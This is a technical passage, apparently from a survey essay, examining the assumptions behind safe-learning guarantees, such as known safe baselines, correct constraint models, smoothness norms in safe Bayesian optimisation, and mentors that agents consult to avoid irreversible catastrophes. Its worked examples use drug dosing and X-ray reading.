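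All the zero-violation bounds assume that someone has already shown the baseline is safe, and they leave out the runs needed to show it. Hoeffding's inequality gives a rough estimate of how many that takes. If costs lie between 0 and 1, then after n independent runs the probability that the true average exceeds the observed one by more than w is at most exp(−2nw²). For w = 0.01 and a probability of 5%, n is ln(20)/0.0002, or about 15,000 runs, which is 15 times the 1,000 episodes in the example. At 95% confidence, the certificate may still be wrong one time in 20, in which case the learner could break the limit from its first episode. Reducing that risk to one in 1,000 takes about 35,000 runs.

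Not every baseline needs such precise records. Earlier analyses mostly assume that the learner knows the baseline's cost exactly, but Zuo and Stradi require only an upper bound on it. A cautious upper bound makes κ smaller, which raises the fee. Suppose the baseline really costs 0.4, the limit is 0.5, no policy is safer, and the observed average happens to equal the true one:

| Earlier runs of the baseline | Slack they establish (κ) | Fee: 1/(κρ) |
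|---|---|---|
| 185 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 600 | 0.05 | 200 |
| 15,000 | 0.09 | 111 |

Going from 600 runs to 15,000 saves only about 90 episodes later, so the extra precision isn't worth the additional runs if the baseline has this much slack. But if the baseline's true cost is 0.48, the clinic needs all 15,000 runs to establish a slack of 0.01, and 600 runs would not even be enough to show that the baseline is safe.

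A learner can also measure the baseline's cost while it learns. In the method that Pacchiano and colleagues describe, the learner first runs the baseline for between 8 ln(1/δ)/κ² and 32 ln(1/δ)/κ² rounds, where δ is a small probability of error that they set to 1/T². For κ = 0.1 and a million rounds, that is between 22,000 and 88,000 rounds, and the regret from these does count. But the method still assumes that the baseline is safe, and measures only by how much. If the baseline might be unsafe, running it to find out could break the limit.

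The usual reply is that many industries already have both the policy and the data. Pacchiano and colleagues give the example of a company's current strategy, which is safe, performs reasonably well, and has a reward and cost that the company can be expected to know. Stradi and colleagues argue that real applications often have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. A website with 100,000 visitors a day can complete 15,000 runs in less than four hours. A clinic that treats 2,000 patients a year would need seven and a half years, but if it has already used its standard regimen for that long, it needs to do little more than analyse its records.

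I find this reply convincing for an established operation that changes slowly. The theorems then describe the extra cost of improving on what it already does, which is what its managers need to know. Doing nothing can also be a reasonable baseline, even though it usually earns little. With a cost limit of 0.5, a policy with zero reward and zero cost has a factor (1 − r₀)/κ of 1/0.5 = 2. A current strategy with a reward of 0.9 and a cost of 0.45 has the same factor, since 0.1/0.05 = 2.

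The records help only if they still describe the patients the clinic will treat. Zuo and Stradi let losses change arbitrarily, but they assume that costs come from one fixed distribution and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. If the clinic begins to see older patients, its standard regimen may cause more side effects than the records show, and the guarantee no longer applies. A clinic that opens to treat a new disease has no records, and even leaving patients untreated may break its limit. It would have to accept violations while it searches for a safe policy, or get one from someone who can already judge which treatments are dangerous.

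## Assuming that the form of the constraint is known

A clinic with perfect records of its standard regimen still has no data on doses it has never given. The mixing rule limits how many patients receive an untested treatment, but it doesn't protect those who do. If the limit on side effects applies to every dose, the clinic has to predict the side effects of a new dose before anyone takes it, and it can do that only by assuming something about how side effects depend on the dose.

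Suppose a drug causes an average of w days of side effects per unit of dose, and a clinic must keep the average at or below 10 days. The clinic doesn't know w, but it knows that dose 3 is safe. It gives that dose to a group of patients, who have 6 days of side effects on average, and estimates that w is 2. Because of sampling error, w could be as high as 2 + e. The clinic therefore permits doses up to 10/(2 + e), which are safe even if w is that high. With e = 0.5 the highest permitted dose is 4, and it approaches 5 as e shrinks.

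The values of w that fit the data form a confidence set. With several drugs, w becomes a list of numbers, and the clinic permits a combination of doses only if it would be safe for every w in the set. This works only under realizability, the assumption that the true model is among those the learner considers, which here are straight lines through zero.

### A wrong model that fits the data

Now suppose that the body copes with the drug up to dose 3, but each further unit adds 5 days of side effects instead of 2. The highest safe dose is then 3.8. The clinic has seen only dose 3 and below, where a straight line fits perfectly. If e is 4/√n after n patients, and the observed average equals the true one, the clinic permits the following doses:

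| Patients at dose 3 | Highest plausible w | Highest permitted dose | True average days at that dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.0 | 3.33 | 7.7 |
| 64 | 2.5 | 4.00 | 11.0 |
| 400 | 2.2 | 4.55 | 13.7 |
| 1,600 | 2.1 | 4.76 | 14.8 |

After 16 patients, the clinic is safe only because it is still too unsure to raise the dose much. More data at dose 3 make it less safe, because the confidence set allows for random differences between patients but not for an error in the form of the model. The clinic would notice the mistake after treating people at dose 4, but those people would already have exceeded the limit on average. A wrong model reduces reward in an ordinary bandit, and here it also invalidates the safety guarantee.

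A learner can protect itself if it knows how wrong its model might be. In this example, some straight line through zero comes within 2.25 days of the true average at every dose up to 5. If the clinic knew this, it would conclude from the 6 days at dose 3 that the slope of that line could be as high as (6 + 2.25)/3 = 2.75. A larger dose x could then cause up to 2.75x + 2.25 days, which is more than 10 for any x above 3. The clinic would stay safe, but the model would no longer justify any increase in the dose.

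### When the best safe action is on the boundary

Even if the linear model is correct, the learner may do worse because it is uncertain where the limit lies. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) considers actions described by d numbers, such as the doses of d drugs. The average loss and the constraint are both linear functions of them. The weights in the loss are unknown, but a known matrix B converts them into the weights in the constraint. After each action the learner sees a noisy loss, but it never measures the constraint.

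Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, spends the first T′ rounds picking at random among actions small enough to be safe for any weights up to a known size, and then estimates the weights. After that, it plays the action with the lowest optimistic estimate of loss among those that are safe for every plausible set of weights.

After a first phase of T′ rounds, the estimates have an error of about 1/√T′. If the best safe action lies on the boundary of the safe region, the learner has to stay about that far inside it, and so loses about 1/√T′ in each later round. Over T rounds, the total loss from caution is about T′ + T/√T′. This is smallest when T′ is about T^(2/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3), the same as for a clinic that fixes the length of its trial in advance.

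If the best safe action lies a distance Δ inside the boundary, the learner can be sure it is safe once the error falls below Δ. This takes about 1/Δ² rounds, after which safety causes no further regret, so regret grows like √T. That is 100 rounds for Δ = 0.1 and 10,000 for Δ = 0.01, but the full formula can give much larger numbers. With four dimensions, a threshold of 0.5 and the other scales set to 1, it gives 12,800 rounds for Δ = 0.1, even without the factor for statistical confidence.

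The learner needs to know Δ, or a positive lower bound on it, to set the length of the first phase. Otherwise only the T^(2/3) bound applies. Amani and colleagues tried estimating Δ during the first phase. This reduced regret in simulations, but they did not prove a better bound for it.

The favourable case, in which Δ is positive and the best safe action lies inside the boundary, occurs only when the limit does not reduce reward and its dual variable is zero. This follows because Amani and colleagues assume that the set of actions is convex, so the learner can choose any point between two available actions. If a better action existed beyond the boundary, the learner could move slightly towards it from the best safe action, improve its result and still be safe, which contradicts the first action being the best safe one. Whenever the limit does reduce reward, the best safe action is therefore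 on the boundary and the bound is T^(2/3).

This argument fails if the clinic has only a short list of fixed doses, because the best permitted dose may then be well inside the limit while a better one lies beyond it. Amani and colleagues use a finite list of this kind in their simulations.

The distance of other actions from the boundary can also matter. In *Active Learning with Safety Constraints*, Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2022) let the learner test any action and require only that its final choice be safe to within ε. Showing which side of the boundary an action is on takes a number of tests inversely proportional to the square of its distance from the boundary. Their algorithm can skip many of these tests because it can discard a poor action without determining whether it is safe.

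### Paying for feedback instead

Safe-LUCB has difficulty partly because the loss may contain no information about the constraint. Suppose the loss from drug 1 depends on one weight and the drug's side effects depend on another. The clinic could then give drug 1 forever without learning whether a higher dose would be safe.

*Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019) gives the learner a noisy measurement of the constraint after every action. Its regret bound is of order √(d³T), even if the best safe action is on the boundary of the safe set, which matches the known bound for the same method without a constraint.

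The method, Thompson sampling, randomly perturbs its estimate of the reward weights and plays the action that then looks best. At first the best safe action, x, may not look safe, but a scaled-down version of it does. Moradipari and colleagues make the perturbations larger, so that this smaller action often looks at least as good as x really is. When the learner plays actions close to x, it also measures the constraint at those actions, so it can soon move closer to x. The shortfall in reward in round t shrinks roughly like 1/√t, so the total over T rounds grows roughly like √T.

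The larger perturbations multiply most of the regret bound by 1 + 2LS/C, where C is the threshold and L and S limit the size of the actions and weights. With L and S equal to 1, the factor is 5 for C = 0.5 and 21 for C = 0.1. The zero action has a constraint value of 0, so its slack is C. C therefore plays the same role as κ in the work by Pacchiano and colleagues, who widen their error margins by a factor of 1 + 2/κ. The abstract's claim that the regret "remarkably matches" the unconstrained result is true of the powers of d and T but not of this factor.

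Regret also leaves out the time it takes to measure the constraint. A clinic may know within a week whether a patient has recovered, but need months of follow-up to count the days of side effects. The algorithm uses the measurements from all earlier patients to choose the next patient's treatment, so the clinic would have to treat people far more slowly or act on incomplete data.

However, the extra measurements do not account for all of the improvement. If the constraint uses the same weights as the reward, the reward already measures it. Moradipari and colleagues show that their √T bound then holds in Amani and colleagues' setting without any separate measurement, even on the boundary. In that special case, the T^(2/3) bound came from the earlier method or its analysis. Amani and colleagues left open whether that bound could be improved in general.

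Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, also obtain regret of about √T when the reward measures safety. Each action must have an expected reward of at least b, and the learner knows a baseline action whose expected reward is at least b₀ > b. The best action is at least as good as the baseline, so it never violates the limit, and its distance from the limit is at least b₀ − b. The learner knows this positive lower bound from the start.

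### Choosing a direction first

The scaling argument suggests a more direct method. In *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023) choose an action's direction separately from its size. For a clinic, the direction is the ratio between the doses of several drugs, and the size is the overall dose. Their algorithm, ROFUL, finds the most promising action among those that might be safe, shrinks it until it is almost certainly safe, and plays the result.

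With constraint measurements, ROFUL has regret of order d√T/b, where b is the threshold. This improves on the bound for Thompson sampling by a factor of √d, but the bound still grows as b shrinks. If the best direction is clearly better than the rest, the number of times ROFUL chooses a wrong one is bounded, up to logarithmic factors. If the learner also knows how much better it is, a modified version can then focus on the size of the action, and the term that grows with √T no longer depends on d.

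Hutchinson and colleagues assume that the set of actions is star-convex: if an action is available, so is every scaled-down version of it, down to zero. A clinic that may give any dose of one of three drugs, but never combine them, meets this assumption even though its set of actions is not convex. A surgeon choosing between two operations does not meet it, because an operation can't be scaled down. The linear model must also hold for the scaled-down actions, so that a tenth of a dose causes a tenth of the side effects.

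For a finite number of directions, a second algorithm has a bound of order √(dT)/b². With ten directions along the coordinate axes and b = 0.1, the bound is about 316√T, compared with 100√T for ROFUL, so the better dependence on d does not make up for the small threshold. ROFUL also had lower regret in a simulation with ten such directions.

### Smooth constraints and the reachable optimum

Many constraints are not linear. Engineers tuning a robot's controller, for example, may know only that similar settings give similar performance. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, searches for the best setting without testing any whose performance is below a threshold h. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe how it works:

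1. It starts from a few settings that it knows to be safe, and fits a Gaussian process to the results. This statistical model predicts the performance of every setting and gives a standard deviation for each prediction, which is usually larger far from the tested settings.
2. It subtracts β standard deviations from each prediction to get a lower bound on performance.
3. It extends the safe set using a Lipschitz constant, a known limit on how fast performance can change. If the lower bound at a safe setting is 0.3 above h, and performance changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, every setting within 0.15 is safe.
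4. Among the safe settings that might be best or might help it extend the safe set, it tests the one it is least certain about.

SafeOpt converges to the best setting it can reach safely from its starting point. Suppose settings 0 to 3 and 7 to 10 are safe, but everything between them is dangerous. The best performance is 5 in the first range and 9 in the second. A learner that starts in the first range may never certify any setting in the second as safe. Reaching 5 satisfies the theorem, so the shortfall of 4 does not appear as a loss. A second starting point between 7 and 10 would help more here than any improvement in the algorithm.

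Later methods keep this target but reach it with fewer tests or in more complicated systems. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) adds a safety check to an ordinary optimiser. It investigates a setting's safety only when the optimiser suggests that setting, so it does not waste tests on mapping the whole safe region. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to vehicles and robots that must travel to each place they measure and be able to return safely. It assumes that the equations of motion are known and only the hazards are unknown.

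The best action's distance from the boundary also matters here. Hutchinson and colleagues note that work on safe Gaussian-process bandits typically assumes that the best action is not exactly on the boundary.

### Guessing how smooth the function is

The lower bound in step 2 is valid only if β is large enough. In theory, β is the sum of a term for noise and a bound B on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which is a set of functions determined by the type of smoothness the learner assumes. The norm is larger for functions with bigger or faster swings. SafeOpt therefore requires that the function belong to the assumed space, which is the realizability condition, and that its norm be at most B.

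Fiedler and colleagues report that every implementation they know of replaces the theoretical β with a rule of thumb, often a constant such as 2. They tested the consequences on a randomly generated function, running SafeOpt 10,000 times from random safe starting points:

| How the algorithm set β | Runs that tested an unsafe setting |
|---|---|
| Constant 2 | 2,862 |
| Theory, with the true norm | 0 |
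| Theory, with the norm set too low, at 2.5 | 1,338 |

In the two cases based on theory, the permitted failure probability was 1%, or about 100 runs out of 10,000. With the wrong norm, the algorithm failed about 13 times as often. The function belonged to the assumed space throughout, so the wrong norm alone was enough to invalidate the guarantee. These results are for one function, and the failure rate would differ for others.

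Choosing a very large B avoids this danger but slows learning. In the bound by Prajapat and colleagues, the number of measurements grows with the square of the multiplier that contains B, so doubling B can roughly quadruple that number. A large enough B can stop exploration altogether, because no new setting looks safe. Users also cannot easily tell which values are large, according to Fiedler and colleagues, who know of no way to derive a bound on the norm from ordinary engineering knowledge.

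The safety of an algorithm called LoSBO depends only on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on measurement noise. In the drug example, suppose the clinic knows that one more unit of dose never adds more than 10 days of side effects. An average of 6 days at dose 3 then shows that doses up to 3.4 are safe. At dose 3.4 the true average is 8 days, which permits doses up to 3.6, and further steps approach the true limit of 3.8. If the clinic wrongly assumed that one more unit adds at most 2 days, it would permit dose 5.

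LoSBO is guaranteed to be safe if its two assumptions hold. It also explored well in experiments, but Fiedler and colleagues have not proved that it always will. It suits machines better than patients, because one patient's result can be far from the average. If the number of days a patient has side effects can differ from the average by up to 6, a patient who has them for 6 days shows only that the average is no more than 12.

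### Estimating the norm from data

Other researchers keep the norm but try to estimate it. The algorithm in *PACSBO* (2024) estimates the norm as it explores, and treats it as a local quantity so that it can explore faster where the function is smooth. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) prove statistical guarantees for such an estimate and use it to tune controllers in simulators and on a real inverted pendulum, a pole that the controller must keep upright.

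These methods treat the unknown function as random. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) objects that many control problems involve one fixed function, to which a guarantee averaged over possible functions may not apply. It also explains why data alone cannot provide an upper bound on the function's norm. The learner can calculate the norm of the smoothest function that passes through its data, but the true function may vary more between the tested points and so have a higher norm.

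Their own method calculates this lower bound on finer and finer grids and extrapolates to the limit, assuming that the function is somewhat smoother than the space requires. On test functions with known norms, its estimated upper bounds were accurate to within 0.6%. One of them, 4.49873, was below the true norm of 4.49880, so the estimates are not guaranteed upper bounds, although an error that small would rarely matter.

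The method needs noise-free measurements on a dense grid, and every measurement must be safe. The tests used up to 513 grid points in one dimension and 6,561 in two. A learner that could safely test such a grid would have little need for SafeOpt. The method is more useful when engineers want a fast approximation of a slow controller, because they can query the slow controller on a computer without risk.

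Even a perfect estimate of the norm would not help if the function were outside the assumed space. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, call membership in the space "in most cases a harmless assumption" and the norm bound "a severe limitation". The longer 2024 paper is more cautious about membership, noting that a function can fall outside the space merely because the learner chose the wrong length scale. It mentions research on Bayesian optimisation with misspecified models, but those algorithms may test unsafe settings, so limiting the regret from a wrong model does not necessarily limit the harm.

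### Learned features in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the learner also has to predict which states its actions lead to. Turchetta and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by studying deterministic systems. The version of SWEET for large state spaces instead learns the relevant features and assumes realizability.

If the learner's candidate features don't include the true ones, some error remains however much data it collects. Suppose the best candidate assigns up to 2% of the probability to the wrong states at each visit, and a whole episode costs at most 1. Each visit can then add 0.02 to the error in predicted cost, or 0.08 over four visits. A clinic that knew this could lower its limit by 0.08, but that would reduce a baseline slack of 0.1 to 0.02. Since κ² is in the denominator of SWEET's leading term, this alone would multiply the term by 25. If the error were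 0.03 per visit, the total of 0.12 would exceed the slack, and the clinic could not safely leave its baseline.

When a neural network supplies the features, the size of this error is usually hard to establish. Good predictions on past episodes are weak evidence that the error is small, because those episodes came from policies the clinic already considered safe. The table of drug doses shows the same problem, since the straight line had no error at any dose the clinic had tested.

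### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Defenders of these methods can reply that nobody can predict the effects of an untested action without assuming something. Turchetta and colleagues point out that if a constraint has no regularity, the only way to find out whether a decision is safe is to try it. If the effect of dose 3.1 could be completely unrelated to the effect of dose 3, neither a doctor nor an algorithm could learn anything about it from a million patients given dose 3.

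This defence is sound, but it does not justify every assumption equally. Fiedler and colleagues argue that a safety assumption should have a clear meaning to the people who rely on it and a connection to what they already know. Engineers can sometimes derive a Lipschitz constant from physics or detailed simulations, and they can also overestimate it on purpose. If the clinic assumed that a unit of dose might add 20 days of side effects instead of 5, its first step above dose 3 would be 0.2 instead of 0.8. It would need more steps to approach dose 3.8, but it would remain safe. The plain linear model has no comparable setting to make more cautious. The clinic would have to add an allowance for model error, and it could not tell from data on doses up to 3 how large that allowance should be.

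## Asking a mentor instead of taking the risk

A clinic that raises a dose too far can usually lower it for the next patient, but some mistakes can't be corrected. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an agent with two actions. One earns a reward of 1 per step for as long as the agent keeps choosing it. The other leads to a trap, where the agent earns 0 forever, whatever it does. An agent that doesn't know which action is which can only guess, and a wrong guess adds 1 to its regret at every later step.

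Most learning theory rules out traps by assuming that the agent can always recover, or by resetting it after each episode. Another approach is to give the agent a baseline policy in advance. The results below instead rely on a mentor, whom the agent can ask what to do while it is learning.

### Why regret has to vanish

Suppose a program reads chest X-rays and decides, for each scan, whether the patient needs an operation. It can also ask a radiologist. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, model problems of this kind. They use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. The payoff in each round is the probability that the chosen action causes no catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of getting through all T rounds, and the agent tries to make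 this product as large as possible. Its regret is

log(product of the mentor's payoffs) − log(product of the agent's payoffs).

If the regret is r, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−r) times the mentor's. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and there are T = 1,000,000 rounds. A regret of √T = 1,000 would be a good result in a bandit problem, but here it means that the agent survives with probability e^(−1,000). Even a regret that stayed at 1 forever would leave only a 37% chance of survival, while a regret of 0.01 would give 99%. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the total regret, not just the average per round, to approach zero as T grows.

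With a perfectly safe mentor, the total is lower for longer planned runs, because the designer tells the algorithm the length T in advance and a larger T makes it more careful from the first round. Within a run, the total can't fall, since no later success cancels an earlier risk.

### When the agent asks

The agent never observes its payoffs, since in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. For each scan, the algorithm does roughly the following:

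1. It picks a policy at random from a list of candidates, favouring those that have agreed with the mentor so far.
2. With a fixed probability p, it asks the mentor regardless of what the scan looks like, and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have answered differently.
3. Otherwise, it checks what the chosen policy recommends and looks through its stored answers for the most similar scan on which the mentor recommended the same thing. If even that scan is too different, it asks.
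4. If the scan is similar enough, it follows the policy.

The random questions limit the number of mistakes to about 1/p², ignoring a factor for the size of the candidate list, and the similarity check limits the harm from each mistake. Plaut and colleagues assume that advice carries over between similar inputs, a condition they call local generalization. If the agent applies the mentor's advice about one scan to another, the probability of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between the two scans.

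Suppose a scan has one relevant feature, the size of a spot, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a million scans, the theorem sets p at 0.1 and the permitted distance at 0.0001. With L = 1, the agent makes about 100 mistakes that each add at most 0.0001 to the risk, so its regret is about 0.01. It asks the mentor roughly 100,000 questions at random and up to about 10,000 more because a scan is unfamiliar.

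With n features, regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Both the regret and the share of scans that need a question therefore go to zero, but the speed depends heavily on n. Ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Features (n) | Questions for a million scans | Regret | Survival relative to the mentor | Scans needed before the agent asks about only 10% |
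|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 99% | 1 million |
| 4 | 464,000 | 0.22 | 81% | 10¹⁸ |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 | 60% | 10⁴² |

If each answer takes three minutes, the radiologist would spend 5,000 hours helping the one-feature program and about 23,000 hours helping the four-feature program. Reading every scan would take 50,000 hours.

The random questions also don't become rarer during a run, because p depends only on the planned length. Plaut and colleagues suggest the usual remedy for an unknown T, which is to restart the algorithm and double the planned length each time, so the agent asks less often after each restart. But the risks it took in earlier stretches still count, so the total regret levels off at a constant, about 0.05 in the one-feature example with a first stretch of a million scans. A designer can make it smaller by starting with a longer stretch.

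### What the guarantee depends on

The mentor must follow a fixed policy, always giving the same answer for the same scan. This policy must belong to a class the agent knows, which is another case of realizability. The class must also be simple enough to learn, and Plaut and colleagues define this precisely in two ways.

One way uses the VC dimension, the largest number of scans for which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of decisions. Consider rules of the form "operate if the spot is larger than some threshold". This class has a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold can recommend operating on a small spot but not on a larger one. If the VC dimension is finite, the theorem also requires that the scans not concentrate too heavily on a few cases. The other way uses the Littlestone dimension, which limits the number of mistakes an adversary can force by choosing each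 scan after seeing what came before. It is infinite for thresholds, because the adversary can keep choosing a spot size in the middle of the range still in doubt.

Plaut and colleagues prove that without a learnable class, even with a perfect mentor, any algorithm whose number of questions grows more slowly than T has a worst-case survival probability that goes to zero. Their proof divides the range of inputs into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and an answer in one section gives no information about the rest. With more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them, and about half of its guesses are wrong.

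For a million inputs and 10,000 questions, the proof uses 100,000 sections. With L = 1, regret is about 1.25, so the agent has about a 29% chance of surviving. For 10¹² inputs and 100 million questions, the share of inputs that prompt a question falls from 1% to 0.01%, but regret rises to about 12.5 and the agent's chance of surviving falls to about four in a million.

Local generalization is just as necessary. Plaut and colleagues show that without it, the problem is impossible even for a class with finite VC dimension and well-spread inputs. Their example is spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm, which probably carry similar risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, size in millimetres would be the wrong measure of similarity, and the agent would need one that treats those two spots as different. The agent doesn't have to know L, but L multiplies its regret. If L were 100 in the one-feature example, the bound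 would rise from 0.01 to 1, and the guaranteed survival rate would fall from 99% to 37% of the mentor's.

Plaut and colleagues describe avoiding catastrophe under these conditions as "no harder than online learning without catastrophic risk". That is a fair description of which policy classes an agent can learn, but the agent may still need more help or data than it would if its mistakes were harmless.

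### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent can avoid every catastrophe and still be useless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) therefore considers an agent that also has to earn reward, in a process where its actions determine the next state and nobody resets the process. The paper compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the agent falls into a trap that the mentor would have avoided, it loses reward at every remaining step.

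Their proof turns this problem into simpler ones by three reductions:

1. They start with an ordinary learner that hears the correct action after every round. They convert it into one that asks at random about k times in T rounds, which multiplies the bound on its mistakes by at most T/k.
2. They add the similarity check. The regret from catastrophes is then at most L times the permitted distance times the number of mistakes.
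3. They show that if this regret is at most R on every problem of this kind, the same algorithm loses at most (T + 1)R in reward.

In the last reduction, a wrong action counts as a small chance of sending the process somewhere the mentor would not have gone. Over the whole run, these chances add up to at most about R. Going off course can lose at most the reward of all T steps, so the expected loss is at most about TR.

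For T steps and n features, the bounds on regret and on the number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With one feature and a million steps, that is about 32,000 questions and a loss of about 32,000 reward out of a possible million. With ten features, both figures are about 534,000. In the later paper, Plaut and colleagues call these bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They also list the need to measure similarity perfectly as a limitation.

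The exponent is the same as in a 2012 result by Ortner and Ryabko for processes with infinitely many states in which every mistake is recoverable, so irreversibility doesn't make regret grow faster here. That is a real achievement, but Ortner and Ryabko's learner has no mentor, and they measure its regret against the best policy.

### What earlier results ask of the mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that starts with a finite or infinite list of possible worlds and a prior probability for each. The true world must be on the list, and the mentor's policy must be on a similar list of policies. The agent updates its probabilities as it sees the results of its actions. It then selects the most probable worlds until their total probability reaches β, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across them.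 It tends to ask the mentor when the mentor might get much more reward than this cautious policy would.

In the limit, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and its probability of asking goes to zero. Neither result establishes how long this takes, and if the probability falls slowly enough, the agent can still ask an unlimited number of questions. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite bounds on performance in environments this general. Exact calculation is also infeasible unless the list of worlds is very simple.

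Their safety theorem covers events that have never happened before, even if the designers can't define them. The probability that the agent ever causes such an event before the mentor does is at most

(1 − β) / (c·w),

where w is the prior probability of the true world. The list also contains a copy of the true world in which the event ends all reward forever, and c is the prior probability of that copy divided by w. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, keeping the risk to 1% requires 1 − β to be at most 10⁻¹¹. The agent must then guard against extremely improbable worlds, which also makes it readier to ask for help. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could make all the decisions for an initial period, after which w might be close to 1. Then 1 − β = 10⁻⁵ would be enough, but the mentor would have worked through that whole period.

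Kosoy makes stronger assumptions about the mentor, whom she calls an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state it must have a probability above some ε of choosing the best action. The agent starts with N equally probable hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, one of which must be true. It takes an action on its own only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. Otherwise it lets the advisor decide.

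Kosoy's agent approaches the performance of the best policy, even if the advisor rarely chooses the best action. The agent discounts future rewards by a factor of γ per step, which gives it an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. The bound on the number of delegations grows like the fourth root of this horizon, which is about 32 for a million steps. But the bound also contains a factor of N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, the product is about 32,000, before counting further factors for ε and the number of actions.

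| | What the mentor must do | What the agent must have | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | Follow a fixed policy from a known, learnable class | A valid measure of similarity | The mentor |
| Cohen and Hutter | Follow a policy on the agent's list | A prior that includes the true world | The mentor |
| Kosoy | Avoid every trap and sometimes choose the best action | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | The best policy |

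### The mentor's ability and time

Measuring regret against the mentor can hide a poor result, as other comparison policies can. Suppose the radiologist has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on each scan. Over a million scans, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 37%. An agent with a regret of 0.01 has almost the same chance, so it succeeds by the theorem's standard. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, "perhaps that application should be avoided altogether".

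The mentor's excess caution also carries over to the agent. If the radiologist never recommends an operation, an agent that never operates has zero regret, however many patients an operation would have helped. The algorithms in both papers by Plaut and colleagues learn only from the mentor's answers, so they cannot discover that another choice would earn more. Cohen and Hutter's agent can discover this. In one of their examples, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

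Regret also leaves out the mentor's time. The later paper by Plaut and colleagues treats the number of questions as a separate objective, because it isn't clear how to weigh questions against reward. That is reasonable for a general theorem, but a hospital has to pay for both the questions and the mistakes. It also has to keep a radiologist available for scans the agent doesn't ask about, since the agent can't predict when it will need help. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) includes the expense of asking in the problem. Its agent labels each item either by calling a costly expert or by guessing without feedback.

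The main defence of these results is that although the total number of questions keeps rising, the average per decision goes to zero. In the standard theory of online learning, the learner is shown the correct action after every round, and the effort of providing it isn't counted. A learner that asks about one scan in ten therefore uses fewer answers than it would normally be given. In many high-stakes jobs, a doctor or a backup driver is also already supervising the system.

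This defence works well for simple problems. With one feature, the rate of questions in the 2025 algorithm for avoiding catastrophe halves when the number of scans grows 64-fold, which a large hospital network could manage. With four features, halving the rate takes about 262,000 times as many scans, so the network would still ask the mentor about roughly the same share of them. Existing records of the mentor's decisions could reduce the number of questions, as Plaut and colleagues suggest, though making those decisions also took work.

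Liaw and Plaut (2025) argue in *Learning When Not to Learn* that a mentor for every system may also become impractical as more systems are deployed. They replace the mentor with an option to abstain, which always earns zero. If the agent doesn't abstain, it runs an existing policy that works well on familiar inputs. It can then earn at most 1 per round but may lose any amount. Its average regret goes to zero if the inputs come from one fixed distribution and similar inputs have similar rewards. But abstaining teaches the agent nothing, and Liaw and Plaut prove that if every input is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The agent can avoid losses by abstaining every time, but over a million rounds it may miss up to a million in reward that a mentor could have told it was safe to collect.

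## The theorem that constrained learning is no harder than ordinary learning

In the settings covered so far, a learner's choices usually determine both the harm it does and the data it gets. Much of machine learning is simpler. A hospital that wants a program to read chest X-rays can train it on old scans with known outcomes. No patient is at risk until the hospital uses the program, so safety concerns only the finished program. Chamon and Ribeiro prove that requirements do not make learning harder in this setting.

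### PAC learning with and without requirements

Suppose the hospital has a set of past scans, each labelled with whether the patient needed an operation, and a class of candidate rules for classifying them. It wants the rule with the lowest error rate on future patients. In "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, it succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it finds a rule whose error rate is within ε of the lowest in the class. The class is PAC learnable if some number of scans, which depends only on ε and δ, is enough for every distribution of patients. This definition does not require realizability, the assumption that some rule in the class makes no errors, so even the best rule may be poor.

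The usual method is to pick the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the past scans. With enough scans, the observed error rate of every rule in the class is close to its true error rate at the same time, so the apparent winner is nearly the real one. The number needed is of order

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where d is the VC dimension, the measure of a class's complexity from the previous section. For d = 10, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, that is about 5,200 scans, ignoring constants. For ε = 0.01, it is about 130,000.

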